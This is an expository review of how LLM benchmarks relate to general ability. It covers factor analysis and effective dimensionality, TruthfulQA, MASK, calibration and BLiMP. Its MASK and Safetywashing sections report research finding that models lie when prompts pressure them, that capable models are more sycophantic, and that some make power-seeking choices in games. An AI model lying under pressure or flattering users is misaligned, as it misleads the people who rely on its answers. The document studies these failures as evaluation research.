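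The mix of models is a more likely cause. For example, developers may have trained many of the models in the subset heavily on mathematics and neglected other kinds of reasoning. Sha and Zhao also suggest that selection or training style contributed, but they do not test this. They describe the 188 models as all those with public scores on the leaderboard's subtasks. However, another researcher obtained BBH subtask scores for 4,395 models from the same leaderboard, so it is unclear how these 188 differ from the rest.

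The sign of the correlation between MATH and MuSR depends on which models are compared, so the reversal does not show that they measure opposing abilities. The overlap between BBH and MMLU-Pro is much better established because it appears in every group.

### Dimensionality rises again among the strongest models

Sha and Zhao also sorted the 4,576 models by overall score and calculated effective dimensionality for overlapping groups of 500. Dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle of the ranking, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. When they resampled models from the upper-middle and strongest groups, the difference between the two was 1.08 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.35).

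The rise may occur because the best models come from developers with different priorities, such as reasoning, knowledge or following instructions. Models in the upper middle of the ranking may differ mainly in general ability. If so, a benchmark that looks redundant across the whole ranking could still separate the leading models. This explanation would fit Epoch AI's finding that Claude and OpenAI models have different strengths.

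The result needs some caution, because sorting models by overall score restricts the range within each group and makes trade-offs between benchmarks more likely. Strong trade-offs lower effective dimensionality just as strong positive correlations do. Sha and Zhao attribute the fall in the middle to scores becoming more positively correlated, but the measure alone cannot show this. The confidence interval is also probably too narrow, because it treats models as independent when many come from the same families. The strongest models here are open models from before the leaderboard closed in early 2025, and they are far behind the leading models of late 2026.

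A ceiling on scores may also change the result. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, effective dimensionality fell by 28% as the average success rate rose from 25% to 66%. The trend disappeared when Sha and Zhao kept only 70 tasks on which the spread of results had stayed about the same, so the apparent loss of dimensions came at least partly from tasks that nearly every model could now solve. But the fall on the Open LLM Leaderboard became stronger when they rescaled the scores within each group, so changes in spread do not explain it.

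### Separating model size from capability

Ryan Othniel Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that factor analysis can mistake a model's size for an ability. Methods from psychology do not account for model size because people have no equivalent of a parameter count that strongly predicts their results on most tests.

Kearns used scores from 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BBH, which include counting objects, detecting sarcasm and following a series of swaps. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each subtask's score from the number of parameters and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the share of variance on the largest dimension fell from about 62% to 49%, so size accounts for some of the overlap but not all of it. Parallel analysis supported five factors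 before the adjustment and six after.

The full model, which Kearns calls the structured capabilities model, has two parts. First, each capability depends partly on size:

capability = *w* × log(number of parameters) + remainder

The remainder lets two models of equal size differ in ability. Second, the capabilities and an error term for each subtask together predict an adjusted score:

adjusted score = ln((*s* − *c*) / (1 − *s*))

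Here *s* is the share of correct answers and *c* is the share expected from guessing. The adjustment accounts for the S-shaped curve that scores usually follow as models grow, starting near the guessing rate and leveling off near 100%. On a four-option test, an increase from 90% to 95% adds 0.77 to the adjusted score.

In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, the largest factor explained 72% of the shared variance and the next explained 16%. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the ordinary analysis mostly reflected model size, and that the general ability found by Ilić and Gignac probably did too.

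But Kearns also fitted a control that adjusted the scores without including size, and its three main factors had 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. The change of scale therefore removed the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no further difference. A factor's share also depends on how the analyst rotates the axes, so a more even split does not mean that the subtasks have become less correlated.

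The three factors could reflect levels of difficulty as much as kinds of ability. The first loads on simple counting and parsing, and rises at small model sizes. The second loads on tasks such as detecting sarcasm and judging causes, and rises at larger sizes. The third loads on keeping track of many steps, and appears mostly in the largest models. Even if a single ability grew steadily with model size, easy, medium and hard tasks would improve at different sizes.

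The adjustment also magnifies noise near the guessing rate. On the same four-option test, an increase from 26% to 27% adds 0.71, almost as much as the increase from 90% to 95%. Most of these subtasks have 250 questions, so luck alone can easily change a score by two or three percentage points.

To test usefulness, Kearns hid one subtask at a time, used the weaker 80% of models to learn how scores on it related to the capabilities, and predicted the top 20%'s scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for capabilities from principal component analysis, and 3.56 for size alone. The gap between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. The much larger error for size alone is good evidence that models differ in more than their number of parameters.

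Parameter count only partly measures scale, because one model can be trained on ten times as much text as another with the same number of parameters. Controlling for parameter count therefore leaves much of the difference in computing power and data between models, and more of either could also raise many scores at once. Kearns's results support including parameter count in these analyses, but they do not show that general ability does not exist.

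### Noise can make a test look distinct

Random error in two sets of scores lowers the correlation between them. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose a general-ability score has a reliability of 0.95, and researchers compare it with three invented tests.

| Test | True correlation with general ability | Reliability | Observed correlation | Variance that looks separate |
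|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate test, closely related | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 27% |
| Noisy test, closely related | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 69% |
| Accurate test, less closely related | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 68% |

The noisy test looks as distinct as the one that measures something else. Researchers can tell them apart only if they know the tests' reliabilities, which they can estimate by, for example, comparing models' scores on two halves of each test. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities then recovers the true correlation. For the noisy test, this is 0.55/√(0.95 × 0.40), or about 0.9.

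Noise also raises effective dimensionality. Six tests of the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.60, would correlate at 0.60 and have an effective dimensionality of 2.1, which is more than the Open LLM Leaderboard's 1.7. Noise may help explain the value of 2.65 among the leaderboard's weakest models, many of which probably guess on the harder benchmarks.

Reliability depends on the models as well as the test. On a benchmark with 250 questions, luck makes the scores of models that get half of them right vary with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is about 0.96. If it is only 5 points, the reliability drops to about 0.71. A narrow range of models therefore weakens correlations both by reducing the real differences between models and by making luck a larger part of the remaining variation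 in scores.

Adding questions reduces only some kinds of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks graded by language models, splits the variance in scores into parts for the model, the question, the judge and their combinations. It uses three runs because a single run cannot separate chance from a repeatable interaction between a model, a question and a judge. If a judge tends to favour certain models, only adding judges can reduce that error.

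A judge's preferences are also harder to detect than random error because they affect scores consistently. Maimon and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to mark all their written tasks, including TruthfulQA. If it favoured some models' writing style, scores on these tasks would rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the questions. Comparing two halves of TruthfulQA would not reveal this bias, because the same judge would mark both.

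### Whole benchmarks and single questions give different numbers

Answers to single questions correlate much less than benchmark averages do, even if only one ability matters. Suppose a test has 200 questions that all depend on the same ability, but luck and the details of each question keep the correlation between any two at 0.1. Average scores on the two halves of the test would correlate at 0.92. Effective dimensionality would be 67 for the 200 questions and 1.1 for the two averages.

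MMLU-Pro shows this pattern in real data. Its 14 subject scores have an effective dimensionality of 1.1, but when its questions, about 12,000 in all, are treated separately, the value is 6.8 for one set of 47 models and 20.8 for another set of 118. The difference between 6.8 and 20.8 comes largely from the number of models. A table of random numbers with *T* questions and *N* models has an effective dimensionality of about *TN*/(*T* + *N*), which is 47 for the smaller set and 117 for the larger one. The MMLU-Pro values are both between 14% and 18% of those for random numbers.

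BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, had the highest effective dimensionality of the benchmarks Sha and Zhao compared under their standard procedure. For one version with 1,140 tasks and 153 models, the effective dimensionality was 29, but only eight components were larger than those in shuffled data. When they split the models randomly into two halves and compared the components from each half, the first matched well (0.86), the second matched moderately (0.69), and all the others were below 0.5. The estimate could therefore be 29, eight or two, depending on how strict the test is.

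More detailed scores can lower the share of variance that the second component explains. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use software tools, that share is 26% when each of the 20 categories counts equally but only 5% when the analysis uses single questions. Equal weighting probably gives small, unusual categories too much influence.

The studies that found one, three and eight factors all analysed benchmark or task averages, so the level of detail does not explain why their counts differ. But *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* reports a factor made up mainly of TruthfulQA questions, and such a factor can appear only when single questions are analysed.

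Sha and Zhao warn that effective dimensionality is not a count of abilities. In simulated data with right and wrong answers, it was 1.5 to 8 times the true number of dimensions. A correction for this kind of data roughly halves the values. They advise against comparing benchmarks whose sets of models or table sizes differ greatly. When they reduced BigCodeBench from 153 models to ten, its effective dimensionality fell from 29 to 7. They recommend recalculating as new models appear, and note that two tests can rank today's models the same way and still require different abilities.

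### Counting rules can disagree by a factor of six

Kaiser's limit of 1 stays the same however few models a study has, whereas parallel analysis takes its limits from random data. A common version works as follows:

1. Shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models. This keeps the spread of the scores but destroys any relationship between benchmarks.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled table and repeat many times.
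3. Keep the first real factor if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the first eigenvalues from the shuffled tables. Do the same for the second, and stop at the first failure.

Sha and Zhao compared the two rules on question-level data from four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kaiser's rule | Parallel analysis | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 43 | 9 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 27 | 4 | 7.9 |
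| LiveCodeBench | 6 | 3 | 6.2 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 8 | 3 | 1.5 |

On SWE-bench Verified, Kaiser's rule keeps more than six times as many factors as parallel analysis. In simulations where the true number of factors was known, parallel analysis recovered it more accurately than effective dimensionality did. The last row shows that Sha and Zhao are wrong to call effective dimensionality an upper bound, because it can fall below the number of factors when one factor is much larger than the others.

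Parallel analysis can also miss real factors when one factor dominates. In *One Capability or Many?*, the first factor left so little variance that parallel analysis would have missed a second unless it accounted for almost two thirds of what remained. This may be why three factors predicted held-out scores slightly better than one did.

The counting rule thus plausibly explains much of the gap between one factor and eight. Maimon and colleagues have released their table of scores, so other researchers could run a parallel analysis to check whether the smaller factors, including the one on which GPQA has the highest loading, are larger than chance would produce.

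## Whether TruthfulQA measures truthfulness or general ability

At first, TruthfulQA seemed to measure something other than general ability, because larger models did worse on it but better on nearly every other test. In 2021, Lin and colleagues tested several sizes of model from four families, and in each family the largest model was less truthful than the smallest. The best model scored 58%, compared with 94% for a person. They had expected larger models to do worse, because a model that predicts its training text more accurately should also reproduce the misconceptions in that text more often. If the pattern had lasted, it would have been strong evidence that TruthfulQA does not measure general ability.

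### Larger models began to score higher

The 2021 pattern was partly about how much models said. These are GPT-3's results with the standard prompt.

| Parameters | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

About 23% of the smallest model's answers were true but uninformative, compared with 2% of the largest model's. The largest model gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative, as did the largest models in the other three families. But larger models also stated more falsehoods, with the share of informative but false answers rising from 58% to 79%. Larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version, where models don't write answers, so uninformative answers don't fully explain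 why smaller models scored higher on truthfulness.

Lin and colleagues tested whether odd phrasing caused the poor results by changing one to three words in each question, which turned it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions, so the main cause seems to have been the misconceptions themselves.

The pattern soon reversed. Lin and colleagues added results for newer models, including InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human preferences to follow instructions. Among the larger InstructGPT models, multiple-choice scores rose with the number of parameters. The improvement was slow, and a straight-line extrapolation gave only 48% for a model with 10²⁰ parameters, though Lin and colleagues expected faster progress.

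The clearest evidence that training caused the reversal comes from a model that Anthropic trained to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Larger versions did better than smaller ones with this training but worse without it, as larger versions of GPT-3 had. A larger model has probably learned both the myth and its correction, and the extra training makes the correction the more likely answer.

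But instruction training cannot be the only cause. Gopher, a DeepMind model, also improved at large sizes, and it differed from other models because its developers had filtered its training text more heavily for quality. Base models have had no instruction training, yet by 2024 the more capable ones also did better on TruthfulQA.

### The Safetywashing study

That last finding comes from *Safetywashing*, in which Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. A developer could do this with TruthfulQA by training a larger model and reporting its higher score as a gain in honesty.

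They studied 26 chat models and 27 base models, all with public weights and between 0.5 billion and 180 billion parameters. Twelve benchmarks supplied the capabilities score:

- **Mathematics:** GSM8K and MATH
- **Knowledge:** MMLU, MedQA and ARC
- **Common sense:** HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and COPA
- **Logic and puzzles:** LogiQA and BBH
- **Predicting the last word of a passage:** LAMBADA

For base models, the capabilities score captured 78% of the variance, slightly more than for chat models. Chat models' capabilities scores ranged from −7.6 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.9 for Mixtral 8x22B. The table gives rank correlations with the capabilities score. Ren and colleagues reversed the scoring on some safety measures so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

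| Measure | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPQA | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBQ, items with the extra sentence | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| BBQ, ambiguous items | −0.37 | 0.31 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| Brier score on MMLU* | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Calibration error on MMLU* | 0.20 | 0.03 |

*Correlation with accuracy on MMLU, not with the capabilities score.

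More capable models were more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated the answer the user seemed to prefer. The last two rows measure calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.83 with training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), about as strong as their correlation with the capabilities score. Ren and colleagues conclude that in chat models TruthfulQA "seems to be a rebrand for accuracy". They call this a jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things differ because they have different names.

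With only 26 chat models, the correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.91, so general ability could account for between 38% and 83% of the variance in TruthfulQA ranks. For base models, the interval is about 0.43 to 0.85, so the gap between chat and base models may be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger because related models are not independent, and eight of the 26 belong to the Qwen-1.5 family. Still, even 0.62 is far above the 0.40 that Ren and colleagues treat as low.

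### The unexplained third

General ability leaves a third of the variance in TruthfulQA scores unexplained, and luck in the choice of questions can explain only a little of that. With 817 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, luck accounts for about 5% of the variance. The capabilities score also contains some error, but its reliability should be about 0.96 because it is a component that captures 71% of the variance in twelve tests. Correcting for both sources of error raises the correlation between the two scores to about 0.85 and leaves a little under 30% of the variance in TruthfulQA scores unexplained.

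Most of the remainder is therefore probably repeatable. It could reflect real differences in truthfulness, but it could also come from the scoring method, faulty answer keys or exposure to the test during training.

TruthfulQA's scoring method may also create differences between models that have nothing to do with truthfulness or ability. MC1 checks whether a model gives the true option the highest probability, but that probability depends on the option's wording as well as its truth. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared the MC1 results of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, with the full answers it wrote to the same questions. More than 200 questions that MC1 had marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been right. For example, one question presupposes that Californian visionaries all got their ideas from taking something. The model accurately wrote that the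 user was probably referring to a stereotype about LSD, but MC1 had marked the question wrong. Developers train their models to write in different styles, so this problem could create lasting differences between models' scores.

The answer key also has faults. According to Bang and colleagues, one answer about cannabis laws in Asia became wrong when Thailand decriminalised the drug for a time. Another is that there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, though some research suggests otherwise. Whether a third is correct depends on what counts as "big" oil reserves. Such problems may not be very common, since the two outside checkers that Lin and colleagues recruited disagreed with only 6% to 7% of the reference answers. Some of those disagreements were probably the checkers' mistakes, but they also checked the answers before any had gone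 out of date.

Errors in the answer key affect TruthfulQA's correlation with general ability only if they lower some models' scores more than others'. More knowledgeable models may lose the most points. When asked what "WIKI" stands for, Llama explained that the word comes from Hawaiian, but the correct answer in the key was that it does not stand for anything. Errors like this would lower the correlation and make TruthfulQA look more distinct from general ability than it is.

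Training on the test could have the opposite effect. Bang and colleagues write that TruthfulQA is saturated because its questions are in models' training data, but they rely on earlier reports for this. If more capable models have seen more of the questions, the exposure would strengthen the correlation between TruthfulQA scores and general ability. It would add to the variation in scores that ability doesn't explain only if equally capable models had seen different amounts.

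Real differences in truthfulness probably also contribute. The two versions of Anthropic's model learned from the same text, yet one improved with size on the multiple-choice form and the other got worse, so something other than knowledge must have made the difference. But no study has divided the unexplained third among these causes, and it would be wrong to attribute all of it to truthfulness.

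### Shortcuts in the multiple-choice forms

TurnTrout's decision tree did well on TruthfulQA with the questions hidden, which raised the worry that models could pass by recognising what a true answer looks like. How serious this problem is depends on the multiple-choice format. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin explain that many evaluators now show a model all the options together and ask it to pick one, instead of comparing the options' probabilities. A model can then rule out options that paraphrase one another, since only one answer can be correct. Ren and colleagues scored the options by probability, so this particular shortcut does not explain their results.

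The revised form, with one true and one false option, removes that shortcut but leaves others. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negative words. Without access to the questions, it correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of negative words was the most useful feature, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Some of this difference is expected in a test about misconceptions, because the right response to a false belief is often "no".

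In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to choose between TruthfulQA's two answer options without seeing the question, and it was right 83% of the time.

That figure overstates the problem. Many of TruthfulQA's options are complete statements, so a model that knows which one is true doesn't need the question. Namjoo and colleagues note that a language model's success on such pairs largely reflects knowledge of the world. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) makes a similar point about multiple-choice tests in general. Models sometimes succeed without the question by working out what it must have been, which takes skill.

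Models may also leave available shortcuts unused. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested 12 models on 820 common-sense questions chosen to expose reliance on cues in the answer options. The models did not rely on these cues when they could also see the question. The study did not include TruthfulQA, so it is only indirect evidence about that benchmark.

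Namjoo and colleagues tested this more directly. They removed the pairs with the strongest surface cues until their classifier could label only 52% of the answers correctly, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. Across 14 open models, the rankings on the cleaned and full versions correlated at 0.915. Random subsets of the same size correlated with the full version at 0.961 on average, and 8% of them fell below 0.915. Surface cues therefore seem to have little effect on which models do better. But these models range from very weak to moderately capable, which would keep the correlation high even if the cues affected how similar models ranked.

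The cues matter more when someone uses TruthfulQA for training. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers to recognise true statements, using the full test and the cleaned one separately. They tested the classifiers on new pairs in which the false answer had the features typical of TruthfulQA's true answers. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B got 27% right after training on the full test and 45% after training on the cleaned one. Five of the nine did clearly better after training on the cleaned version. On ordinary factual questions, the choice of training version made no clear difference to any of the nine.

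The same audit found a flaw in HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognise invented answers. In its question-answering part, false answers average 11.2 words and true answers 2.3, and Namjoo and colleagues could separate them almost perfectly by surface features. This part correlated at only 0.18 with the capabilities of chat models in the *Safetywashing* study. That low correlation may reflect how different models react to long answers, so it does not establish that HaluEval is a more distinct measure of truthfulness than TruthfulQA.

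### Written answers reward caution

In the version of TruthfulQA where models write their own answers, the truthfulness of the same 26 chat models correlated at only 0.33 with the capabilities score, compared with 0.81 for MC1. The interval for the 0.33 correlation runs from about −0.07 to 0.63, so it barely overlaps with the one for MC1.

Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers, and a model could still score well by declining to answer. When they multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, the correlation rose to 0.73. Even a weak model can avoid false statements by declining to answer, but a model needs knowledge to give answers that are both true and informative.

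GPT-3's truthfulness score depends heavily on how cautiously it answers. The 175-billion-parameter model was truthful on 20% of questions with the standard prompt, 58% with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness and 12% with one that encouraged falsehoods, though its knowledge was the same in all three cases. The prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the share of answers that were both true and informative only from 18% to 21%. Nearly all of the gain in truthfulness came from answers such as "I have no comment".

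The written form therefore measures propensity (what a model tends to do) as well as capability (what it can do when it tries). This may help explain why TruthfulQA had the highest loading on its own factor in Maimon and colleagues' study, which used written answers, but looked much more like a capability test in Ren and colleagues' study. If developers differ in how cautious they make their models, truthfulness scores will partly reflect caution, which science and mathematics tests do not pick up and which is not quite what most people mean by truthfulness.

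More capable base models tended to write more true answers (a correlation of 0.75 between truthfulness and capabilities) but fewer informative ones (−0.49). Lin and colleagues found the opposite in 2021.

### MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Even a perfect version of TruthfulQA would not show whether a model is honest. A model can state a falsehood because it has learned the wrong fact, or because something in the situation leads it to contradict the answer it would otherwise give. TruthfulQA counts both as failures. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the earlier *Safetywashing*, describes a test that separates the two causes.

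MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. In most of them, evaluators ask a model about the same fact in two ways. One prompt creates pressure to give a false answer without directly telling the model to lie. A prompt in this style might make the model a spokesperson for a tobacco company and have a journalist ask whether smoking causes lung cancer. The other prompt asks about the fact neutrally. The scoring works as follows:

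1. The evaluators ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief.
2. A second language model reads the answer given under pressure and identifies what it claims, if anything.
3. If the claim contradicts the belief, the answer counts as a lie. Evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief do not.
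4. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies. Accuracy is the share of examples in which the model's belief is true.

A model's "belief" here is only the answer it gives consistently when it is not pressured, so the test does not depend on whether models have beliefs in the human sense. A model that sincerely repeats a myth is therefore inaccurate but honest. The automatic scoring agreed with human labels in 86% of 150 checked examples.

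Among the leading models, rates of lying ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty (with an interval of about −0.80 to −0.28). These correlations use compute rather than a capabilities score, but compute is a good substitute because the two correlated at 0.97 among base models in the *Safetywashing* study.

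The negative correlation exaggerates how much honesty declines as models grow. Small models often lack a consistent belief, so they have fewer opportunities to lie by this definition. Llama 3.2 1B lied in 13% of examples but was clearly honest in only 14%. When *The MASK Benchmark* excluded cases without a belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. The correlation disappeared in a stricter version that ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once.

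The correlation between honesty and accuracy also depends heavily on which models are included. Across all 32 models in the published table of scores, the rank correlation is about −0.55. Among the 13 models with accuracy above 70%, it is about +0.47, mainly because two Claude models were both the most accurate and among the least likely to lie. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. There is strong evidence that honesty does not rise with ability the way accuracy does, but much weaker evidence that honesty falls.

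MASK may also partly measure how well a model follows instructions. Many of its pressure prompts give the model a role or a goal, and a model that follows instructions well may adopt the role more fully. More capable models tend to follow instructions better, so they could look less honest. Their dishonesty would still matter to anyone they misled, but to reduce it, a developer would need to decide when a model should refuse an instruction, not just teach it to value the truth.

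Some interventions change a model's honesty without changing its ability. A system prompt asking Llama-2-7B to be honest raised its honesty score by 12 percentage points, as one would expect if honesty is a propensity. However, the models in these results date from early 2025 or before, so the scores provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

*Safetywashing* found a similar difference between tests of ethical knowledge and tests of ethical behaviour. ETHICS, which asks models to recognise moral considerations in everyday situations, had a correlation of 0.82 with the capabilities of chat models. MACHIAVELLI, which records power-seeking and harmful choices in text adventure games, had a correlation of −0.50 when scored so that higher meant better behaviour. Ren and colleagues think that tests of knowledge are more likely to correlate with ability than tests of propensity,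 but they warn that this should be measured rather than assumed.

### Calibration can be measured apart from accuracy

A truthful model should also indicate when it might be wrong. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Whether calibration looks distinct from general ability depends almost entirely on the formula used to measure it.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be correct. For a model's confidence in its chosen answer, it splits into two parts:

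Brier score = mean of (*p* − *c*)² + mean of *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is its accuracy at that confidence. The first part is calibration error. The second part becomes small when a model is nearly always right, so it mostly rewards accuracy.

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but always states 100% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Another is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is worse, at 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Root mean square calibration error is the square root of the first term alone, so the second model correctly scores better on it, with 0 against 0.1.

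This explains the last two rows of the earlier table. On MMLU, chat models' accuracy correlated at 0.96 with the Brier score but at only 0.20 with calibration error. The correlation with calibration error was higher on two other datasets, at 0.39 on MedQA and 0.48 on PIQA. Both figures are above Ren and colleagues' own limit for a low correlation, so their claim that results were much the same on other datasets is too strong for calibration error. After they adjusted each model's confidence with a standard correction, the three correlations between calibration error and accuracy ranged from −0.08 to 0.31. Calibration is therefore clearly easier to separate from ability than TruthfulQA is, though it may not be fully independent.

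Chat models also had larger calibration errors than base models, so the kind of training that helped InstructGPT avoid misconceptions may make models worse at expressing uncertainty. A single "truthfulness" score would hide this, because the gain in avoiding misconceptions would partly offset the loss in calibration.

### A test that follows ability can still be useful

TruthfulQA's subject is just as important even if scores correlate strongly with general ability. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical myth needs a correct answer, whether it comes from honesty, knowledge or general ability. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can capture a desirable property and still depend mainly on capabilities. They think the property will then probably improve as models become more capable, and that safety researchers should work on problems that greater ability will not solve.

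Someone choosing between two models can reasonably use TruthfulQA to pick the one that repeats fewer misconceptions. But a developer who wants to show that a new method makes models more truthful needs a comparison that holds ability constant, such as the same model before and after applying the method. Ren and colleagues doubt that requiring such comparisons is enough, because researchers have often ignored rules like this once a benchmark became popular. They prefer measures that control for ability by design, as calibration error does.

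The relationship between TruthfulQA scores and ability has reversed once and could reverse again. TruthfulQA covers only short answers to general questions. Lin and colleagues warned that a high score does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field, in long texts or in a long conversation with someone trying to mislead it.

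## Whether BLiMP and social-bias tests stand apart from general ability

Maimon and colleagues placed the grammar test BLiMP and the social-bias test BBQ on the same factor. With loadings of 0.57 and 0.73, this factor alone would make their scores correlate at about 0.42. In Burnell and colleagues' older set of models, the two tests correlated at 0.04. There is no obvious reason why a test of verb agreement and a test of stereotypes should rank models alike, so each should be compared with general ability separately.

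### Comparing probabilities differs from asking for a judgement

A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(sentence) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

BLiMP scores depend on which sentence in a pair gets the higher probability. The two sentences use almost the same words, so rare vocabulary lowers both probabilities about equally. Random guessing would score 50%.

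*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the HELM collection, uses a slightly different rule, dividing the logarithm of each sentence's probability by its number of tokens. This can reverse the result when the sentences have different numbers of tokens. Suppose the acceptable sentence has 8 tokens and a log-probability of −40, and the other has 9 tokens and −42. The acceptable sentence scores higher under the whole-sentence rule, but the other scores higher under HELM's rule because its average is −4.7 rather than −5.0.

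A model can also pass a whole-sentence comparison for the wrong reason. It may give "The cats are numerous" a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" because "are numerous" is a common phrase, even if it does not give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The cats". *BLiMP* checked for this by comparing only the probabilities at the critical word. Average scores were similar under both methods, though some models' scores on particular constructions changed a lot.

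Asking a chat model to judge the sentences also tests how well it follows instructions, and a bias toward one answer can distort its score. A model that calls nearly every sentence acceptable when shown them one at a time will score about 50%, even if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in every pair.

Maimon and colleagues used written instructions for all their tasks, including BLiMP. They revised each instruction until at least 70% of the outputs from each of ten models were usable, then kept other models if at least half of their outputs were usable. If unusable answers counted as wrong, a model that could judge 90% of the pairs correctly might score from 45% to 90%, depending on how many of its answers were usable.

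### Agreement is easy, and some rules of meaning and word order are hard

The 96.4% human agreement with BLiMP's labels comes from majority votes among twenty people, who judged five pairs from each of the 67 sets. Individual judgements matched the labels 88.6% of the time. A model that scores 90% therefore scores higher than the typical person in this exercise, though some of the human errors were probably due to inattention.

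The following table compares individual human judgements with results from GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) and an LSTM (an older type of neural network). The sentence pairs are invented.

| Construction | Acceptable / unacceptable | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The girls hurt themselves / herself | 91.7% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Determiner and noun | He sold that lamp / that lamps | 85.4% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
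| Subject and verb | These dogs bark / barks | 80.1% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Verbs and their objects | Tom was teasing Ana / sleeping Ana | 73.2% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Words such as "ever" | The guests have really left / ever left | 51.7% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Quantifiers | No child ate more than / at least two plums | 64.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Question "islands" | Which cakes is Ana baking? / Which is Ana baking cakes? | 46.6% | 70.6% | 84.9% |
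| All twelve categories | | 69.8% | 81.5% | 88.6% |

("Islands" are parts of a sentence from which English does not let a speaker move a question word.)

GPT-2 was close to human level on agreement but about 15 points behind on quantifiers and islands. Its accuracy on agreement fell by 22 points when another noun came between the subject and the verb. In "The sisters of Cheryl bake", for instance, the singular "Cheryl" can lead a model to wrongly predict "bakes".

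A model can score well on one set without having learned the general rule. A clause after "what" must omit its object ("Ana knows what the man found"), while a clause after "that" must include it. The models usually rejected sentences like "Ana knows what the man found the key", but they failed on the reverse error, "Ana knows that the man found", although the same rule covers both.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure. BLiMP's developers answer that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so the comparison remains fair, but this doesn't address the lack of variety. A thousand pairs from one template provide much less evidence about a model's grammar than a thousand pairs with different structures.

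### Training text affected scores more than model size

*BLiMP* tested four versions of GPT-2 with between 117 million and 1.56 billion parameters. All scored within about a point of 84%, despite a thirteenfold difference in size. (The main results list one of them at 81.5%, so one of these figures may come from an earlier version of the test.)

The amount of training text mattered more. The developers trained LSTMs on 125,000 to 64 million tokens, with five random text samples for each amount. Each doubling added about 6 percentage points on reflexive pronouns and 4 on determiners, but only 0.8 on words such as "ever" and 0.4 on islands. If those rates continued, human-level performance on the hardest constructions would need well over 10²⁰ tokens.

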